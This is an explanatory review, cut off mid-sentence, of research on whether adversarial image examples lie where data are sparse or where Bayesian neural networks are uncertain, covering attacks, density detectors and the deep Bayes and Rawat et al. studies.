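# Do adversarial examples lie where data are sparse or where a Bayesian neural network is uncertain?

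## Adversarial examples, input density and a Bayesian network's uncertainty

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, puts it in the wrong class. Most research uses images. A neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives the photograph a different label, usually with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported finding an adversarial example for every image tried on every network studied.

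Two hypotheses about where adversarial examples lie have guided attempts to detect them. The first is that they lie where data are sparse. The density p(x) measures how probable an input x is under the distribution that generates the data. Real images lie on the data manifold, a thin part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and altering an image may move it off the manifold. The second hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie where a Bayesian neural network (BNN) is uncertain. A BNN has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each, and it predicts by averaging over many sets of weights.

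If either hypothesis held reliably, a system could compute the density or uncertainty of each input and decline to classify it when the density was too low or the uncertainty too high. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tried this with density, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae measured the uncertainty of four Bayesian networks under attack, and both groups reported success. Whether their results are reliable depends on what they measured and how hard the attacker tried.

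### How an attack finds its input

An attack starts from an ordinary input x with true label y, normally a test image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example as a misclassified input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation limit. This limit is meant to keep the true class the same. In most experiments the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner et al., 2024) lists the customary limits as 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 8/255, about 0.03, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). A change of 0.3 is visible, but MNIST images are almost purely black and white and people still read the digits easily.

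Every adversarial example in this sense is within ε of an ordinary input, so if it lies where data are sparse, the density must fall off within that short distance.

Finding x′ is an optimisation problem. Training lowers a loss L, which measures how wrong the network's output is, by adjusting the weights θ. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does so in one step:

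x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Small changes are enough because their effects add up. If a unit in the network has n input weights of average size m, the attack can shift its output by ε·m·n. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, weights of average size 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

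Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves a point back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the region within ε of the original x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step case of this scheme, so stopping FGSM is an easier test of a defence than stopping PGD with many steps. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

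Because a BNN's prediction is an average over sampled networks, Feng and colleagues attack it using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Some earlier papers instead averaged the gradients of the separate networks, which makes a weaker attack for the usual losses.

An attack's success depends as much on what the attacker knows as on the algorithm. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and with a BNN can draw samples from the distribution over weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about it. Against a detector, this means an attack that tries to fool both the detector and the classifier. The paper also recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each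 fool a network on a different half of the images, each has a success rate of only 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

Adaptive attacks also expose gradient masking, in which a defence looks robust only because the attack received useless gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack that uses a different loss function or only the model's outputs may find them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though the original evaluation of each had included some attempt at an adaptive attack.

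### What a Bayesian neural network computes

Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the weights w. Bayesian training begins with a prior p(w), a distribution over weights chosen before any data come in, and updates it on the training set D by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

The factor p(D | w), the likelihood, measures how well a network with weights w accounts for the training labels. The result p(w | D) is the posterior. For a new input the BNN averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

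p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This integral has no closed form for neural networks, so in practice one samples weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averages their predictions. The BNN classifiers considered here model how labels depend on inputs. No term in these formulas represents p(x), so any information about density has to enter indirectly.

The methods for drawing the samples differ greatly in computation and accuracy. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior density and records its positions as samples. Given unlimited time, these samples follow the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, consider HMC the most precise tool available, but they needed 512 specialised processors to run it on networks of practical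 design. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Their runs still had not fully converged, so even the reference standard in this literature is an approximation. Separate runs agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but for some individual weights they were clearly sampling from different distributions.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) introduced one such method, Bayes by Backprop, which gives each weight its own normal distribution. Each weight then has a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters.

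MC dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The user keeps dropout on at test time, runs the same input through the network several times and compares the outputs.

These methods give different results. Izmailov and colleagues found that the methods requiring less computation produce predictive distributions distinct from HMC's, and that a plain ensemble of separately trained networks came closer to HMC than standard variational inference did. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) notes that variational methods, including dropout, tend to settle around one peak of the posterior and so underestimate uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*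 (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a small regression test in which the uncertainty from MC dropout stayed about the same as the training set grew, although uncertainty due to a lack of data should shrink. An experiment on dropout networks is therefore evidence about Bayesian inference only as far as dropout approximates it well.

### Entropy, mutual information and a network of two

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data themselves, such as a hastily written digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and further training will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more training examples of the right kind would reduce it.

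Three quantities separate the two. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, −Σ p log₂ p over the classes. With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when the average is certain, to 1 bit, when it is split evenly. Expected entropy is what one gets by computing the entropy of each sampled network's own prediction and then averaging. Mutual information is the difference:

mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

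The mutual information is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the true label of x. If all the sampled networks agree, the label hardly helps us choose between them, so the mutual information is close to zero.

A posterior with only two equally probable networks is enough to illustrate this. The classes are "1" and "7", and the table gives the probability each network assigns to "1".

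| Network A | Network B | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

If both networks output a probability of 0.5, they agree that the digit is ambiguous. If one outputs 0.99 and the other 0.01, each is confident but they disagree. The average probability and the predictive entropy are the same in both cases, but the mutual information is zero in the first and almost one bit in the second. A detector based on predictive entropy would therefore reject an ambiguous digit that nobody has tampered with, along with one on which the networks disagree. Smith and Gal prefer mutual information for this reason.

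The table also illustrates that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, whatever the number of networks and classes. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, and expected entropy cannot be negative because no entropy is negative. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, state that mutual information always lies between 0 and the predictive entropy.

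This helps the attacker. If an attack raises the averaged probability of the wrong class to 0.99, predictive entropy is 0.08 bits, and mutual information can be no higher. Mutual information would reach 0.08 bits only if 99 in every 100 networks were certain of the wrong class and the last one were certain of the right class. With only two networks, an average of 0.99 means that neither can give the wrong class a probability below 0.98, so mutual information is at most about 0.01 bits. The attacker need not know that a detector exists, because, as Smith and Gal point out, low uncertainty is a side effect of aiming for a confident error.

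The bound does not determine whether detection works, because a detector compares inputs with one another. If clean digits typically have a mutual information of 0.001 bits, an altered digit at 0.05 stands out despite the bound. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips, when the average probability is, say, 0.55, leaves a predictive entropy of 0.99 bits, so the sampled networks could still disagree by nearly any amount. Detection depends on how far these networks share their mistakes. Early evidence on separately trained networks was mixed. Szegedy and colleagues built minimal perturbations against one small MNIST network and fed the results to another of a different size, which misclassified 6.6% of them. The figure was 20.3% in the opposite direction. Random noise of greater magnitude fooled neither network. Some errors therefore carry over from one network to another, though at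 these very small perturbations most did not. Goodfellow and colleagues found that averaging several models did little to reduce vulnerability.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of the two hypotheses often run together three statements that need separate evidence:

- Adversarial inputs have low density p(x).
- A BNN is uncertain on adversarial inputs.
- A BNN's uncertainty tracks density, being high where p(x) is low and low where p(x) is high.

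Smith and Gal argue that adversarial images lie off the manifold of natural images and that a BNN is in theory uncertain far from its training data, so its uncertainty can stand in for a distance or density that would be hard to compute directly. The argument is valid, but it assumes both that adversarial images lie off the manifold and that the BNN's uncertainty tracks distance or density, and each assumption needs support.

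Low density does not by itself make a BNN uncertain. For example, a model with a single input x might give class 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), with a posterior split evenly between w = 1 and w = 2 and all the training data between −1 and 1. At x = 1, on the edge of the data, the two values of w give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88, and the mutual information is about 0.03 bits. At x = 10, far from the data, both give more than 0.9999 and the mutual information is practically zero, so the model is less uncertain there than at the edge of the data. Neural networks are more flexible, and for many of them uncertainty does rise away from the data, but Gal and Smith stress that this depends on the architecture and that uncertainty can also rise too slowly or not at all.

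Valdenegro-Toro therefore calls it "desirable" for epistemic uncertainty to follow the density of the training set, and describes methods that build this in. One of them, deep deterministic uncertainty, fits a bell curve to the network's internal features for each class and treats low density there as high epistemic uncertainty. MC dropout has no such component. Valdenegro-Toro trained a dropout network on MNIST digits and showed it Fashion-MNIST clothing. Predictive entropy separated the two with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a random garment scored higher than a random digit 97% of the time. Despite this good average separation, some garments received very low entropy and some genuine digits received high entropy, even though no attacker had searched for such cases.

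High uncertainty also does not imply low density, because the posterior depends on which examples were in the training set and p(x) does not. A BNN trained on only twenty images of digits will be uncertain about many ordinary digits. Its uncertainty on adversarial images may likewise come from a small training set or a nearby class boundary, so it does not show that the images are improbable.

Even if a BNN's uncertainty followed data density exactly, some adversarial inputs could lie where data are dense, and the BNN would be confidently wrong about them.

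In this debate, "low probability" has meant both that adversarial examples almost never occur by chance and that they lie where the data density is low. Szegedy and colleagues used the first meaning when they suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" that are almost never met by chance but lie close to nearly every input, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this with a classifier that correctly separates positive from negative numbers unless the number is rational. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier never fails a random test, although an error lies arbitrarily close to every test point. The set of errors has probability zero, but the density at each error is the same as at its neighbours,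 so rejecting low-density inputs would catch none of them. Goodfellow and colleagues came closer to the modern hypothesis when they remarked that classifiers fail at points that lack high probability under the data distribution.

### Most, all, and what a detector needs

Claims about adversarial inputs can also vary in strength. "Most adversarial examples have low density" describes the output of a particular attack. For example, someone might run FGSM on a thousand test images and find that most of the resulting images lie in sparse regions. A different attack would produce a different sample, and the proportion might change.

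The claim that all adversarial examples have low density covers every misclassified input within ε of every ordinary one. A single exception would refute it, but it can't be established by any number of runs. Carlini and colleagues illustrate how weak random sampling is here with a system that fails once in a billion cases. A test of a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it directly.

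A density-based detector has to use an estimate of p(x), which is unknown for real images, and the estimate can be misleading. Valdenegro-Toro recounts a 2019 finding by Ren and colleagues that standard density models often give overlapping scores to familiar and unfamiliar images, because background statistics interfere. The detector must also accept clean inputs, including pictures that random camera noise has moved off the manifold. Even if every adversarial example had low density, many of these harmless pictures might too, and a threshold strict enough to catch the attacks would reject them.

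If a detector catches 99% of the adversarial examples from a fixed attack, an adaptive attack will search for inputs like the 1% it misses. The attack can add the detector's score to the objective that PGD optimises, so that each step makes the input both more likely to be misclassified and more ordinary to the detector, within the same ε.

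## Li, Bradshaw and Sharma: rejecting inputs of low density

Whether such an attack succeeds depends on how density varies close to real images, and early claims that adversarial examples have low probability were not based on measurements of this. Szegedy and colleagues meant only that one rarely finds the pockets containing them by chance. In 2014 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. These images are surely improbable as photographs. But they were not made by changing a photograph within a set limit, so they don't show whether a photograph becomes improbable when each pixel changes by 0.03.

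Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) proposed in *PixelDefend* that adversarial examples lie mostly in low-probability regions of the training distribution. They trained a density model, PixelCNN, on clean CIFAR-10 images. It predicts each pixel from those before it, row by row, and the product of the predicted probabilities estimates p(x) for the whole image. They then attacked a separate classifier with FGSM and three iterative attacks at ε = 8/255. The altered images had systematically lower densities, although PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks. For a statistical test, they ranked each new image by density among the 50,000 training images. An image with a lower density than all of them gets a p-value of 1 in 50,001.

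Random noise of the same size also lowered the density, yet the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly. Low density therefore does not explain the errors, and a detector that rejects low-density inputs would also reject images with harmless noise. Song and colleagues also noted that PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less probable, but not changes that make it more probable.

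They used the finding to build a defence, PixelDefend, which searches the neighbourhood of each input for an image of higher density and passes that image to the classifier. This procedure is known as purification. At ε = 8/255 it raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack tried from 0% to 46%. An attack on the whole system failed because of gradient masking, in which the system's gradients vanished and gave the attack nothing to follow. The researchers took the failure as a sign that adversarial examples against the whole system are hard to find, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* brought the accuracy down to 9% with a better attack.

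*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) re-tested the detector. A density threshold caught attackers who did not know about it, so most adversarial examples from attacks that ignore density have low estimated density. But attackers who optimised for both misclassification and high density found adversarial images with higher estimated density than the originals.

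### One model as classifier and density estimate

In these experiments the classifier and the density model were separate networks. Song and colleagues expected this to help, because a change that fools one network may not fool the other. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2018) instead used one model both to classify inputs and to estimate their density. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma presented this "deep Bayes" classifier in a workshop paper with first results on MNIST, and in a longer paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019.

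An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), how images of each class arise, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x | c) p(c)

The denominator is p(x), so every classification also yields an estimate of the input's density. Such a model might be harder to fool. To turn a 4 into a 9, the attacker has to make the image more probable as a 9 than as a 4. If the altered image is improbable as either digit, p(x) falls and the detector can reject it.

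Deep Bayes models p(x | y) with a latent variable z, a list of 64 numbers on MNIST that can encode features such as slant or stroke width. One network, the decoder, turns z into a distribution over images. The probability of an image together with a label is then an integral over every possible z, which is too costly to compute. The model estimates it by importance sampling. A second network, the encoder q, looks at the image and a candidate label and proposes K values of z that could have produced them:

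p(x, y) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, y, zₖ) / q(zₖ | x, y)

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder sampling some values of z more often than others. The classifier repeats this for all ten labels and normalises the results. Li and colleagues built four generative versions and three discriminative versions from similar parts. The generative versions differ in how z, the label and the image depend on one another. In two of them, GBZ and GBY, the label affects the image only through z.

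They gave the system three detectors:

- The marginal detector rejects an input if −log p(x) is too high, that is, if the density is too low.
- The logit detector does the same with −log p(x, ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted label, and compares the input only with training images of that class.
- The divergence detector compares the predicted probabilities for the ten labels with the average prediction for training images of the same class, and rejects the input if the two differ too much.

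Each detector computes its score on the training images and sets its threshold α standard deviations above the mean score. The researchers chose α to give 5% false positives, so a detector that rejected inputs at random would catch 5% of attacks. The divergence detector does not use p(x), so it works on any classifier, and its successes are not evidence about density.

### Detection on digits, planes and frogs

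Two of the generative models classified fewer than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the main experiments on photographs used only two of the ten classes, planes and frogs. The table gives the results for PGD aimed at the classifier alone, as ranges over the four generative versions.

| Data | ε | Images still classified correctly | Successful attacks caught by the marginal detector |
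|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 80–87% | 34–58% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 27–57% | 50–88% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 6–33% | 84–98% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1–19% | 99–100% |
| Planes and frogs | 0.05 | 67–84% | 6–13% |
| Planes and frogs | 0.1 | 22–67% | 8–14% |
| Planes and frogs | 0.2 | 4–53% | 33–43% |

On MNIST, the density detectors worked well at ε = 0.3 and above, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is already easy to see at that level. At ε = 0.1, the marginal detector caught between one-third and three-fifths of the successful attacks, while the divergence detector caught at least 90%.

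The density detectors failed on images of planes and frogs. At a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, the marginal detector caught 8–14% of successful attacks and the logit detector 8–17%, not far above the 5% that random rejection would achieve. This limit is three times the customary one for CIFAR-10, and people can see the change. The researchers blamed the failure on their model of photographs, which scores reconstructions by squared error on each pixel and so poorly captures what makes a photograph realistic.

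The marginal detector also had a weakness on MNIST against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change and searches for the smallest total change that flips the label. At the attack's most effective setting, the detector caught only 11–21% of the successes. Many of the resulting digits are ambiguous to people too, such as a 4 bent halfway towards a 9. It is debatable whether these count as adversarial examples, since the definition requires the true class to stay the same, but they show that a digit halfway between two classes need not have low density. The divergence detector caught more than 90% of the successes, because the attack stops where the two leading labels are almost tied.

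Results on all ten CIFAR-10 classes improved when the generative classifier modelled the internal features of a pretrained network instead of raw pixels. With features from a middle layer, the marginal detector caught 17–19% of successful PGD attacks at ε = 0.01, 56–60% at 0.02 and about 96% at 0.05, but the attacker did not try to evade it. The detector measured the density of the features, which depends on the pretrained network as well as on the data.

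### The attack on classifier and detector together

In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector. The attack uses PGD to find a change η that minimises

Σₖ log pₖ(y | x + η) + λ · max(0, −log p(x + η) − δ)

The first term lowers the probability of the true label y for each set of sampled z values. The second adds a penalty while the input's density is lower than the threshold δ allows, and is zero once the input passes. The weight λ balances the two terms.

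On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the accuracy of GBZ was 57% under the original white-box attack and 36% under the one that accounted for the random sampling of z. When the attack also targeted the marginal detector, with λ = 0.1, the detection rate fell from 82% to 37%, but accuracy rose to 48%. The researchers concluded from this trade-off that the attacker cannot break the classifier and the detector together.

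Their figures support a less favourable reading. The defender's main concern is the share of images that are both misclassified and accepted, which is the error rate multiplied by the rate of missed detections. When the attack took the detector into account, this share rose from 11% to 33% for GBZ and from 7% to 30% for GBY. About a third of the digits therefore got past both the classifier and the detector, at a limit below the customary one. An attacker who could try several values of λ on each image and keep the best result would do at least as well. On planes and frogs at ε = 0.1, the same calculation gives 38% for GBZ and 67% for GBY.

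The researchers suspected that on photographs the attack kept finding the same "hole" in the model's density, close to images that are typical under the model. If so, the model's density is a poor match for the distribution of real images, and low density under the true distribution might still distinguish adversarial images. The experiment cannot show whether it does, because it measures only the model's density.

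They did rule out the simplest form of gradient masking. Attacks that used no gradients from the model, or that used gradients from a substitute network, did worse than the white-box attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for example, GBZ kept 79% accuracy under an attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs, compared with 30% under PGD.

The densities came from the four generative classifiers and from one discriminative version that also models how images arise from z. The paper included a BNN, a dropout network, only for comparison. This network does not estimate p(x), so the marginal and logit detectors could not run on it. The density results therefore do not cover BNNs, although Gal and Smith later used them in an argument about Bayesian networks. The BNN's accuracy on MNIST fell to 12% under PGD at ε = 0.2. The divergence detector caught 92% of the successful attacks on it at that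 ε, but only 20% at ε = 0.4 and 0.2% at ε = 0.5, presumably because a stronger attack makes the network as confident in a wrong label as in a right one.

### High density where there are no data

A density detector also assumes that an input unlike the training data will get a low estimate of p(x), which Li and colleagues did not test. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this assumption can fail in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow, a model that computes its density exactly, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 images.

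The comparison uses bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.59 bits per dimension. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, the family that includes deep Bayes, also assigned higher density to house numbers. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result, so the effect is not specific to one training run.

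The cause appears to be contrast. The two datasets have nearly the same average image, but house numbers vary less around it. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log density near the average image by a curve that falls in every direction. Under this approximation, a dataset that stays closer to the centre gets a higher likelihood, whatever its pictures show. Making images greyer raised their likelihood, as the approximation predicts. An attacker might exploit this by using part of ε to reduce contrast, to make up for any density lost in flipping the label.

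These models are imperfect, but high density can lie far from typical data even when the density is exactly right. Take a standard Gaussian distribution in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit. Its log density is

log p(x) = −392 · log(2π) − ½‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The densest point is the origin. For a random sample, ‖x‖² is the sum of 784 squared standard normal variables, so it averages 784 and rarely strays from that by more than about a hundred. A typical sample therefore lies about 28 from the origin, and its log density is about 392 nats lower (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm). The origin is e³⁹² times as dense as a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample lands within even 20 of the origin is less than one in 10³⁰, because so little of the space is near the centre.

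In the Gaussian example, a detector that rejects low density would accept the origin. It would also accept a typical sample shrunk to half its size, because shrinking raises the log density by 294 nats. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed rejecting inputs whose log density is unusually far from the average in either direction. In the Gaussian example, this rule accepts only points in a thin shell at a distance of about 28 from the origin. It detected foreign data in several of the cases where a one-sided threshold had failed, though the results varied greatly between generative models.

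An attacker can still change an image without breaking the two-sided rule. An adversarial example starts from a real image, which normally has a typical density already, so the attacker only has to keep the density typical. In the Gaussian, a point can move anywhere around the shell without changing its density.

### Why a nearly perfect model gives no guarantee

Better generative classifiers would not necessarily close the gap. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that a model can be vulnerable even when it is very close to the true distribution. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and required it to be tiny in both directions. For about half of all inputs, there can still be a small change that makes the model misclassify the input with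 confidence while a density threshold accepts it.

Their proof constructs an example. Its logic is easiest to follow with definite numbers, here for 784 dimensions and an attacker who may move a point by a distance of 0.1:

1. Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between 1 and 1.1 from the origin, and one example in a million lies in the ball of radius 1 inside it.
2. Nearly all of class 1 lies in a distant shell, between 2 and 3 from the origin, with one example in a trillion in the inner ball. A point in the inner ball is thus a million times likelier to belong to class 0.
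3. The model is exactly right about class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1.

The model's error is tiny by the usual measure. In 784 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface, and the inner ball makes up only about one part in 10³² of the larger one. Spreading class 0 evenly therefore puts almost all of it in the shell, where it belongs, and the divergence is below 0.0001 nats in both directions. But the model puts only one part in 10³² of class 0 in the inner ball, when the true share is one in a million. Class 1's share there is one in a trillion, far more than the model gives class 0, so the model confidently gives the wrong label in the inner ball.

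An attacker can move almost any example from the class 0 shell, which holds half of the data, inwards by at most 0.1 so that the model classifies it as 1. The true class is still 0, and the model assigns the moved example a higher density than the original.

A better density estimate would not help, because with these numbers the true density is also about 10²⁶ times higher in the inner ball than in the shell. The inner ball is so small that even a millionth of the class is tightly packed there. The adversarial inputs therefore lie where the data are dense, although samples almost never fall there, as with the origin of the Gaussian. The proof concerns detectors that reject low density. A two-sided rule might detect the jump in this example, but it would need a separate guarantee.

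The theorem shows that failure is possible but does not establish how often it happens with real images. To investigate this, Fetaya and colleagues trained generative classifiers based on Glow, which reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10. They attacked the classifier and the density detector together, using the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients, and the boundary attack, which uses only the system's final decisions. The boundary attack starts from a genuine image of the wrong class that the detector accepts, and moves towards the image under attack while keeping the wrong label.

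On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack got past both parts of the system for only 3–6% of images. The boundary attack succeeded on every image, within a total distance of about 0.13 over the whole image. The gradient attack alone would have made this detector look almost unbreakable. On MNIST, the boundary attack failed every time, while the gradient attack succeeded on 14–17% of images. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues' results resemble those Fetaya's group got with the gradient attack, and that the deep Bayes experiments did not include the boundary attack.

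To find out why the boundary attack succeeded so easily on CIFAR-10, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma blended pairs of images from different classes in varying proportions. A half-and-half blend of a frog and a lorry is not a natural photograph, and a good density model should reject it. On MNIST, the density dropped between the two digits, and every blend passed the detector for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed for all 1,179 pairs, even though the threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of genuine test images. On average, the model gave these blends a slightly higher likelihood than the real images they were made from.

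Their explanation is that the label accounts for very little of a photograph's density. A ten-class model assigns a label 99.999% probability when the image is only about 14 nats more probable under that class than under each of the others. The log density of a CIFAR-10 image under these models is about −7,500 nats. Most of that comes from background, pose and texture, and the total varies between images by far more than 14 nats. An attacker can therefore change the predicted label while lowering the density too little to notice.

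Fetaya and colleagues tested this explanation by putting CIFAR-10 photographs behind MNIST digits. The digits remained easy to classify, with 98% accuracy, but the density failed on blended images as it had on CIFAR-10. Success on plain MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs. The success on MNIST is still real, and they cite an MNIST classifier by Schott and colleagues as proof that generative classifiers can be very robust.

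### Density estimates from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have since replaced Glow and PixelCNN as the usual way to model photographs. They mainly learn the score, the gradient of log p(x), which points towards images of higher density. According to the survey *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models* (2025), two central difficulties are recovering the density from the score and the number of samples that any density estimate needs in high dimensions.

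Recent tests of these densities mostly concern foreign data. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains in distinguishing house numbers and uniform images from the training data. Its detector uses the two-sided typicality rule, so it also does not assume that foreign data have lower density. Other researchers measure density on features instead of pixels, as Li and colleagues did with their pretrained network. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) fits a diffusion model to the features that an image classifier extracts. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do the same to find out whether the failures come from density itself or from measuring it on pixels. They also prove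 that likelihood is the best possible detector if foreign data are spread uniformly over the space, but an attacker's inputs are not, because the attacker chooses them to pass the detector.

The low-density hypothesis is now used most directly in purification. *NAPPure* (2025) describes the typical method as treating altered images as deviations from the data manifold and moving them towards higher likelihood, now usually with a diffusion model. This is PixelDefend's idea with a better density model, and its evaluations have had similar problems. Diffusion models involve randomness and many successive steps, so useful gradients take a lot of computation to obtain. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation which found that earlier work had overestimated the gains in robustness.

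The strongest defences on RobustBench, a public ranking, rely on adversarial training, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). This method attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. The paper notes that adaptive attacks have exploited purification's reliance on randomness. It uses diffusion models only during training, to supply extra images and internal representations for the classifier to learn from. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) obtains some robustness without adversarial training by building a classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. Neither method rejects inputs for having low density.

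## Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae: uncertainty of four Bayesian networks under attack

Two of the researchers behind the deep Bayes classifier, Li and Bradshaw, had earlier worked on the second hypothesis, that a BNN is uncertain on adversarial examples. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, attacked dropout networks on MNIST and found that predictive entropy rose with the size of the change to the image, while an ordinary network stayed confident in its wrong labels. Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested a more flexible kind of variational inference. Under FGSM the network's accuracy on MNIST fell almost at once to near chance, but its predictive entropy rose nearly to the maximum. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty,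 and Transfer Testing Robustness*, replaced the last layer of an image network with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that can become less certain further from the training examples. On heavily altered digits, this network's entropy also approached the maximum.

These papers each introduced or promoted their own method and used the attack as one of several tests. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) instead focused mainly on the attack and compared four existing approximations to a Bayesian neural network.

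### Four approximate posteriors and one attack

All four networks classified MNIST digits. Two used methods described earlier, Bayes by Backprop and MC dropout. The third used probabilistic backpropagation, which also gives each weight its own normal distribution but fits it differently. It passes means and variances through the network instead of single numbers, and after each training example it adjusts the weight distributions to match the Bayesian update as closely as normal distributions can. The fourth used the variational matrix Gaussian, which gives each layer's weight matrix one joint normal distribution, so that weights in the same row or column can vary together. None of the four used HMC, so the study provides only indirect evidence about the exact posterior.

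For each image, the researchers drew M = 100 sets of weights and averaged the predictions:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, wₘ)

They then applied FGSM to the loss of this average:

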